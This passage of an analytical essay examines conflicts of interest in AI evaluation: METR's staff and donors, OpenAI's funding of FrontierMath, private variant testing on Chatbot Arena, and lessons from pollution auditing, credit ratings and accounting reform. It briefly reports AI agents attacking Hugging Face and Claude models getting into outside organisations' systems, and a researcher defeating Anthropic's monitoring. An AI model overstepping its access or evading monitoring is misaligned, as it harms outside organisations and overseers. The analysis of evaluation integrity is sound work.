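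A rule can't sensibly cover every holding, because anyone with a pension in a broad stock market fund owns a little of Google, Meta and Microsoft. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, exempts index funds from its staff investment policy but forbids trading in companies on a restricted list. The AI news outlet Transformer is stricter. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars its journalists from owning funds that specialise in AI or individual stocks in companies they cover.

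Some employees of AI developers argue that their friends and colleagues influence them far more than their shares do. They may be right, but selling shares is much easier than changing friends, and an evaluator can verify the sale.

### Careers, relationships and business ties

METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Argentine news site El Destape. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI.

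Researchers can feel loyalty or resentment toward a former employer. The safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 would know where to look for weaknesses in its monitoring. But if one of them wrote a harsh report on it, readers would reasonably wonder whether being fired had affected the findings.

Hopes of a future job are harder to detect because they leave no record. In its fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR called pay at AI companies "skyrocketing", so most good evaluators could expect a large raise if they moved to one. This is less of a problem for evaluators whom several developers would hire, because they could offend one and still work for another.

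Personal relationships raise similar problems. *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict policy for the grantmaker Long Term Future Fund, treats a romantic relationship with an applicant, current or ended within the past year, as grounds for staying out of the decision. The publication Transformer won't let a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company cover that company directly, but it doesn't disclose friendships. In a field as small as AI evaluation, a list of everyone's friends would be long and tell readers little, but an evaluator's close friendship with the manager responsible for the system under test would be worth mentioning.

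An evaluator's employer may also have business with the developer. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic could put pressure on Faculty's evaluators even if none of them works on sales. Accenture could reduce this pressure by keeping the managers who sell Claude away from decisions about evaluators' pay and promotion. Anthropic already has a related barrier, which prevents METR researchers who work with the company on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But that barrier protects information, and whatever barriers Accenture sets up, the same shareholders would still profit from both businesses.

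OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire created a different conflict. Founders and staff who own part of a start-up can make far more from its sale than from a fee for one assessment, so they have good reason not to annoy a likely buyer. An evaluator in this position could agree not to discuss a sale to the developer until some time after publishing its report.

### METR's donors and their investments

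METR's finances became a public controversy in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* says that Bass's post drew nearly 5 million views and that Protos had not checked its claims.

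Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic. He replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Forbes had reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the shares to a non-profit in early 2025, and later estimated the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. A stake of that size would be worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

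The connection to METR is less clear. Bass claimed that the money reached METR through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving, which advises on their donations. According to Protos, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. A commenter answered that Coefficient Giving co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive.

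METR doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving in its public list of supporters, though the list ends with "many others". The list also includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, but METR doesn't identify the funds' individual donors.

Two other names on the list are more directly connected to people who have invested in Anthropic. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. METR also has support from Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded with his wife. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Schmidt and Moskovitz among the others. The announcement doesn't show what any of them owns today.

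Moskovitz's answer addresses the charge that he is enriching himself, but a foundation that owns shares still has more to give away when they rise. If its stake were worth $7.7 billion, a 1% fall would cost it $77 million, more than the $71 million that all of METR's donors committed in six months. A donor in that position has a conflict of interest under the definition used in medicine, even if it plans to give the money away. That doesn't show that the donor has tried to influence a report.

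El Destape reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, also publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. He had been criticising Anthropic for some time. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his accusation that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would suit it.

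If Anthropic benefits from fear of AI, as Sacks's theory holds, an evaluator that wanted to help the company would exaggerate the dangers of AI in general. Bass's theory predicts that an evaluator would play down the dangers of Anthropic's own models to protect its donors' shares. METR's record fits Bass's prediction poorly, since METR publicised how its researcher had defeated Anthropic's monitoring, and it rejected the company's case that automated AI research posed very little risk of catastrophe. Sacks's prediction is harder to test, because an honest evaluator that found serious dangers would also produce alarming reports.

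Two METR investigations may soon allow a better test of bias. METR helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and is now investigating incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide. Readers will be able to compare how much access METR sought from each company, which questions it left out and how strongly it worded its criticism. Because the incidents differ, a milder report on Anthropic wouldn't prove bias, but METR should explain any large difference in its approach.

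METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. METR also bans gifts from developers' employees, but the ban, as worded in METR's *Why donate?*, doesn't extend to investors. A large investor in Anthropic can therefore give METR millions, even though a junior engineer who owns much less of the company can't give $100.

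METR could close this gap by refusing money from anyone with a large stake in a developer, but much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, and some of them invested in AI early. METR would lose less funding by limiting such donations than by banning them. It could, for example, cap the share of its budget that comes from investors in any one developer, and publish both that share and the donors' investments. Unrestricted gifts also help, because the donor can't choose which project they fund. Gifts to METR through the donation site every.org are unrestricted, though donors can still decide not to give again.

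### What strict exclusion would cost

Barring anyone who had ever worked for a developer from evaluating one would be the simplest rule, but it would remove a lot of the field's expertise. Most people learn how companies train large models by working for a developer, and a tester without that experience may not know which records to ask for or when an engineer's explanation is implausible.

A narrower rule can preserve most of the expertise. Suppose there are 100 qualified evaluators, and 60 of them used to work for developers, 20 at each of three companies. A ban on all former employees would leave 40 people to assess the whole industry. Barring people only from assessing their own former employer would leave 80 for each company. If that restriction expired after two years, and half of each company's former employees had left more than two years ago, 90 would be available for each company.

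This arithmetic assumes that people are loyal only to the company they left. A former OpenAI employee may still own shares in it that give her a reason to be hard on Anthropic, so the narrow rule works better if she sells them. The rule works less well for very specialised tasks. If only five people can judge a particular method for monitoring AI agents and three of them helped the developer build it, excluding all three could harm the evaluation more than including one and disclosing the tie.

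### Whether disclosure works

Disclosure lets these experts stay in the field and takes almost no effort. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well it protects people. Students guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more money for accurate guesses. Each received advice from another student who had examined the jars closely.

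Some advisers earned more if the students they advised guessed accurately, and others earned more if the students guessed high. The advisers who profited from high guesses recommended higher values, and they exaggerated more when the students knew how the advisers were paid. Those students discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they did worse than students who knew nothing about the conflict, while their advisers did better.

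Suppose an adviser thinks a jar contains $16 but recommends $20, and the student subtracts $2 and guesses $18. After disclosure, the adviser recommends $24, and the student subtracts $5 and guesses $19. The student discounts the advice by more than twice as much but ends up further from the adviser's real estimate. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and that they may also be making up for the discount they expect.

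The advisers in this experiment were students with no professional reputation to lose, while METR's staff put their names on reports that rivals and critics will read. But someone reading a report on an unreleased model is in much the same position as the people those students advised. Even if the report discloses that its lead author used to work for the developer, the reader can't examine the model and doesn't know how much to adjust the conclusion.

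Later research found that disclosure does more good when advisers can avoid conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose one were more likely to avoid it, and their advice improved. An evaluator that has to list its team's conflicts at the front of every report has a similar reason to choose people without any, though a small organisation may not have that choice.

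People can also find it awkward to act on a disclosure. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that clients trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because rejecting it would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when a third party made the disclosure or the clients could decide in private. Researchers who know an evaluator personally may feel the same reluctance to question a report in public, so it would help if someone other than the evaluator published the conflicts.

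A useful disclosure would give details, for example that the person who scored the hacking test left the developer last year, still owns $2 million of its shares and has no plans to return. "One author previously worked at the company" is less useful because it could describe a summer job ten years ago.

### Recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods

Recusal means that someone with a conflict stays out of the work it affects. It suits conflicts that can't be removed by selling an asset, such as a marriage or a recent job. *Request for Feedback* proposes requiring recusal for relatively few conflicts and disclosing the rest widely, because a small grantmaker would otherwise struggle to make decisions. An evaluator with fewer than 50 staff has the same difficulty, especially when the conflict involves one of its leaders. A chief executive can stay out of one report, but she still sets the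 salaries and priorities of the people who write it. Recusal also doesn't address a conflict created by a donor's shares, because the whole organisation benefits from the donation.

Selling the shares, or divestment, removes the financial interest completely. Until now, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have often been unable to sell freely, because the companies were private and controlled when shares could be sold. A stock market listing would make selling easier. An evaluator who intends to sell next month may have more reason to worry about the price than one who plans to keep the shares for years, so she should sell before she starts work on the evaluation or not take part. Promising the shares to charity is a weaker remedy, since she may still care a great deal about how much the charity receives.

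A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a developer and an evaluator. When someone arrives from a developer, the wait gives loyalties and grudges time to fade, and she can evaluate other companies in the meantime. A wait before leaving an evaluator for a developer makes a job offer less useful as a reward for a favorable report. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. US law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined.

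A year is a long time in AI, and evaluators may have to pay staff more to accept the restriction. A developer could also avoid the rule by promising a job that starts after the year ends. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover offers as well as start dates, and require staff to report any approach from the developer while they are still working on its assessment.

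## Benchmarks paid for by the developers they rank

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI models. An evaluator's loyalties can influence a benchmark score less easily than a written report, because most answers are either right or wrong. But a developer that pays for the questions may see them early. It could then train its model on them, or use them to check which experimental version is improving. A developer may also be able to run a test privately many times and publish only its best score. A company that runs a benchmark may also sell data or testing to the developers it ranks, which gives it a reason to please its largest customers.

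### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many contributors didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work and could read most of it.

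Epoch's contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's role without the company's permission. Epoch asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved about 25% of the problems. In a new version of the FrontierMath paper, Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its support but did not explain what OpenAI owned or could see.

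The LessWrong post drew attention to this in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was providing money, but hadn't named it. Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that the contract would have allowed it to tell all of them that much.

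OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch was still finalising those 50, and planned to give OpenAI the questions but withhold the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore practise on questions that its competitors couldn't see.

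No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to, and Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said it had not used them to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI later released, it scored about 10%. Crouse (2025) examined this gap in *OpenAI's o3*. The released model showed no sign of having memorised the answers, but Epoch's test couldn't confirm OpenAI's earlier figure, which probably came from a different set-up with more computing power.

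The verbal agreement also left a gap that commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out. A company with its own copy of a benchmark can test dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. The benchmark then shapes the final model even though the problems never enter its training data. McAleese said this didn't happen with o1 or o3, but his statement didn't cover later models.

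The 50 withheld solutions make cheating easier to detect, but only if it has a large effect. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. On 50 equally hard problems, chance alone could easily produce a score anywhere from 12% to 38%. Early access could therefore raise a model's score from a true 18% to 25% without the comparison clearly showing it.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. Its results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now says OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. In March 2025 Epoch said the UK AI Security Institute was funding its evaluation work, so OpenAI was no longer the only organisation paying for FrontierMath results.

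OpenAI is still a client, however. It commissioned a harder set of problems, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a FrontierMath data audit among Epoch's work for OpenAI in 2026. That June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. A wrong reference answer lowers the score of any model that solves the problem correctly, so OpenAI's competitors also benefit from corrections. One of them, Google DeepMind, paid Epoch in 2026 to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath.

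### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then calculates each model's score from these votes, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Chatbot Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. The company that runs it, formerly LMArena, is now called Arena.

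*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models. The researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, and used models' answers about their own identity to work out which companies were testing anonymous models. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. A developer could see how all its variants scored, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished. The researchers found no private models from universities and concluded that only some developers knew they could test variants this way.

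Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models do worse on the leaderboard than those of its larger rivals. To see how much private testing could help, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models from other developers in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

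Developers also learn what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. They trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions drawn from the site, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons against a Llama model, while the version trained with the most won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so the model seems to have improved mainly at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask.

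Arena replied that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, and that the scores of Cohere's identical models were within the normal margin of error.

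Arena is right about the margin of error, but a developer that picks the higher of two scores benefits from that error. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address this. Arena said it published only the score of the model a company released, but a company can see the scores before choosing which model to release.

### What the best of many variants gains from luck

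The size of the advantage depends on how much a score varies by chance. On a scale like Arena's, which resembles chess ratings, a 400-point lead means that a model is ten times as likely to win as to lose. If a model wins about half its battles, the standard error of its score is roughly:

standard error ≈ 347 ÷ √(number of votes)

After 1,000 votes, the standard error of a score is 11 points, which matches the margins of error in Cohere's test. If a developer submits several equally good variants, the best score will on average exceed their true level by the standard error multiplied by the average highest value in a sample of that many draws from a standard normal distribution.

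| Equally good variants | Multiplier | Average gain, 1,000 votes each | Average gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

With 27 variants, luck alone would add about 22 points, more than the gap between Cohere's identical copies, which had four models ranked between them. Arena estimated about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table.

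Singh and colleagues gave much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation. They reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. The criticism is fair, because the gain is directly proportional to that amount.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, plus the 11 points of chance variation, the best of 27 would score about 46 points above average. Of those, 35 would reflect a better model and 11 would be luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is a benefit, and most of the gain in this example would be real. But "better" here means more popular with Arena's voters, and the experiment with Arena data suggests that a model voters prefer can be no better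 at other things.

New votes reduce the effect of luck. If the winning variant from the 27 received 2,000 more votes after release, and Arena counted them with the original 1,000, the average gain would fall from 22 points to about 7. If Arena counted only the new votes, the gain would disappear. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted since the release, under the rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which it updated in April 2026. Developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately. A preliminary score may also attract the most attention, since journalists and customers tend to look at a new model in its first few days.

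### Evaluators that sell to developers or belong to them

By June 2026, Arena was selling evaluations to developers and other businesses at an annual rate of $100 million, more than three times the December figure, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, as Roof and Drew reported in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

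The public casts the votes, so Arena can't simply give a customer a better score. But it decides how often each model appears, how many private variants a developer can test and what data it shares. A strict limit on private tests might annoy the companies that pay it the most. There is no evidence that Arena has changed its rules to suit a customer, and it allowed private testing before it had anything to sell.

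Scale AI, which runs leaderboards with secret questions and expert judges, also sells training data to developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an article on the risks of such arrangements, notes that Scale has listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers. If the same experts write a model's training data and then judge its answers, they may prefer that model because its style resembles their own.

The article tests this idea with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of the experts. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then both judged the two trained models on 805 new questions. GPT-4o chose the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude chose that model 39% of the time. The article reports a separate bias for each judge, but both figures come from the same difference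 of 93 votes. The judges disagreed in the direction expected from favouritism, but the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement came from each judge. Human experts might also behave differently.

Ownership ties an evaluator to a developer more closely than a sale does. In June 2025, Meta bought a large minority stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. An evaluator can drop a customer or publish the terms of a contract, but it can't easily remove a shareholder that competes with the other companies it ranks. Arena is less exposed to this conflict because a venture capital firm, Felicis, and the University of California's investment arm led its January 2026 funding round.

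Evaluators can also own shares in the industry they assess. Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies, reasoning that the gains would give it more money when its work mattered most. These shares are part of a diversified portfolio, so a single FrontierMath score is unlikely to affect their value much.

### Safeguards for benchmarks

A hidden test set works best if no developer can read it, including the one that paid for it. Secrecy is hard to maintain because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question an evaluator asks. The evaluator needs either a promise that the developer won't keep the questions or a supply of new ones. *About FrontierMath* describes another collection Epoch has started, made up of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a computer can check. A sponsor can't obtain the solutions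 early because nobody has them, though it could still start work on the problems before its competitors.

Equal limits on submissions would reduce the advantage of large developers. Singh and colleagues suggested a maximum of three private variants per developer at a time, which would cut the average gain from luck from 22 points to 9 in the example above. But a company could test three, withdraw them and test three more, reaching 27 after nine rounds. The limit should therefore cover all the variants a company tests before a release.

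The researchers also wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including scores for private variants, much as trial registries do for drug studies. Readers could then see whether a model at the top of the leaderboard was typical of the variants its developer tested or the luckiest of 27. Developers might object to revealing unreleased work, but Arena could publish the scores under code names once the developer had released a model from the same group.

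Funding notices are the easiest safeguard to adopt. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* proposes that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their dealings with the companies they rank. The notice should appear next to the scores, as Epoch's does, because few people who look up a ranking will read the evaluator's list of clients. It should also list the developers that have seen the questions or answers, and include separate scores for those developers on the problems they haven't seen.

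## What changes when someone else chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that can choose its evaluator has much the same advantage as a company that tests 27 variants on a leaderboard and releases the luckiest. Suppose a model is borderline, and each of five honest evaluators has an even chance of passing it. If the developer approaches them one at a time and keeps unfavourable reports private, the probability that it finds a pass is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If someone else picked one of the five, that probability would be 50%. The evaluator that passed the model can still truthfully say that nobody influenced its work.

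Few developers have time to commission five evaluations before a release, but even two would raise the chance of a favorable result to 75%. Evaluators who use similar methods will also tend to agree, which makes shopping around less useful. But a developer can learn from published reports which evaluators are lenient and hire one of them first.

Developers' freedom to choose their evaluator also gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer's work earns an evaluator a profit of $1 million a year and would normally last five years. If a harsh report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to leave, the report costs the evaluator an average of $2 million (40% of $5 million). A false clean report costs the evaluator money only if someone exposes it. If there is a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost $10 million in fines and lost customers, the average cost is $500,000,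 so an evaluator that cared only about money would write the false report.

For honesty to be more profitable in this example, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million or the chance of exposure would have to exceed 20%. The alternative is to take away the developer's power to end the work. A harsh report would then cost the evaluator nothing, so even a small penalty would be enough to deter a false one. The example exaggerates the temptation to report falsely, because most evaluators also care about being right. But the 5% chance of exposure may be too high an estimate for AI, where few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased model.

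### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's potentially heavy polluters have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that few people trusted. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements.

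The researchers worked with the regulator to test new rules on a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. They paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool raised for the study. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

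Late in the second year, the colleges also tested some plants under the old rules, where auditors didn't expect to be checked. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and other particles in the air, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had put 73% of the plants just under the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

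Under the new rules, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was much less likely to report a plant as compliant under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from Duflo and her colleagues' research network, reports a 28% reduction. The size of the drop depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

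Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was just above the limit. Plants therefore had little reason to fear an honest report of a small violation. An accurate evaluation of an AI model may likewise change little if nobody will act on a bad result.

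### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditors. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants. Some parts also depend on others. If plants had paid into a central pool but still chosen their auditors, they could have kept picking lenient ones. Without repeat checks, auditors could have taken the higher fees and still invented readings.

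There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at plants under these rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomly choose which auditors were eligible for it, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. Auditors whose work had recently been checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that a check could happen there too.

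If each plant has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who falsifies the readings for ten plants has an 89% chance of facing at least one. The new rules therefore made exposure much more likely, and they also removed the fees at stake for the evaluator.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the regulator's staff can influence the choice, and each plant pays a fixed price. 3ie, which funded the study, reports that the regulator had approved the changes in 2012. Neither account covers whether false readings have stayed rare. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could weaken after the two years they studied if, for example, auditors began colluding with the people who checked them.

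### Credit ratings before and after 1974

Credit ratings provide a narrower test, because the payer changed without new checks or random assignment. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Agencies once charged investors for ratings. According to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011), Standard & Poor's switched in 1974 to charging the companies that issue the bonds, four years after its rival Moody's.

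During those four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds for different payers. Standard & Poor's, still paid by investors, gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's, according to Jiang and colleagues. Ratings rose only for the bonds with the greatest conflicts of interest, those likely to bring in higher fees and those issued by weaker companies.

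Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those paid by investors, and it reinterprets the rise in ratings as a sign of better information. Both interpretations could be partly right. A company may tell more to an agency it pays, and the extra information may matter most for risky bonds, where the agency also has most to gain from pleasing the company. Similarly, an AI developer might share more with an evaluator it pays, though METR has obtained deep access without a fee.

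The later record of issuer-paid ratings is worse. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get the top rating for a package of mortgages from one agency would go to another. Many of the packages were far riskier than their ratings suggested. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies under which issuers had to pay up front. An agency could then collect its fee even if the client disliked the rating, but it could still lose the client's next job.

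Returning to investor-paid ratings might only change the direction of the bias, since an investor who already owns a bond may want it to keep a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor they were working for. The bias was weaker when the company had sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a bad rating. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, agrees that shopping for ratings inflates them but argues that removing this incentive wouldn't be enough to make them accurate; agencies would still need a reason to do careful work.

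### The audit reforms of 2002

Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars in consulting fees. Congress responded the next year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the non-audit services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. The act also created a non-profit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them.

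The regulator's budget doesn't depend on the goodwill of auditors or their clients. Public companies and stockbrokers must pay the regulator an annual levy, and the SEC oversees its budget. A company that refuses to pay faces legal action, so it can't withhold money to punish the regulator for a harsh inspection.

But the levy pays for the supervision of auditors, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the SEC testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The reforms made exposure more likely and more damaging, but auditors could still lose fees if they displeased a client. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

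Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the developers they assess or charging to fix the problems they find. Accenture helps Anthropic win customers, so having a firm like it evaluate Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with the spirit of that rule.

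### The Health Effects Institute

Sometimes both sides of a dispute pay for the research. The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that studies air pollution, receives roughly equal funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's carmakers. Kalkar and colleagues note that its separate research and review committees assess projects independently of the sponsors and of each other.

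The Institute's best-known project was its reanalysis of the Six Cities study. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported that people in American cities with more fine particles in the air died sooner. The EPA used the study to justify strict new limits in 1997, and industry groups demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised to keep participants' medical information confidential, so Harvard asked the Institute to arrange an independent check instead. The Institute chose a new team and gave it the data. In 2000, that team largely confirmed the original findings, which supported limits on pollution that comes partly from vehicles.

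Carmakers might have dismissed the same result if the EPA alone had chosen the team, and environmental groups might have dismissed a negative result if the carmakers had chosen the team. The shared funding gave each side less reason to reject a result it disliked. A similar body for AI could arrange second opinions on confidential evidence, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's study of the company's research.

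This arrangement would need payers whose interests really differ, so developers couldn't be the only ones. A government might balance their influence, but some governments also want their own country's developers to beat foreign competitors.

### Proposals for AI

Most proposals for reforming AI evaluation borrow from these cases.

| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator | Main objection |
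|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Developers that agree to join, perhaps with philanthropists | The fund, through its eligibility rules | Developers can stop paying |
| Compulsory levy | An administrator that developers don't control | Developers, by law | A separate oversight body | It needs new institutions and a new law |
| Assignment by a third body | A regulator, an independent committee or a random draw | A central fund, or the developer at a fixed price | The assigning body or a separate regulator | There are few specialists to assign |
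| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The licensing body | Verifiers compete to please developers |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer, which loses money if the evaluator is wrong | Insurers can't cover the largest disasters |

Kalkar and colleagues combine the levy with having a third body assign the evaluator, and the other proposals can overlap too. Brundage and colleagues consider several ways of paying evaluators but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence about how they work.

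### Pooled funds and levies

Tech Policy Press published the most concrete plan for a voluntary fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in July 2025 would have been about $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would also rotate evaluators after a set period with one company and give them a protected way to report interference.

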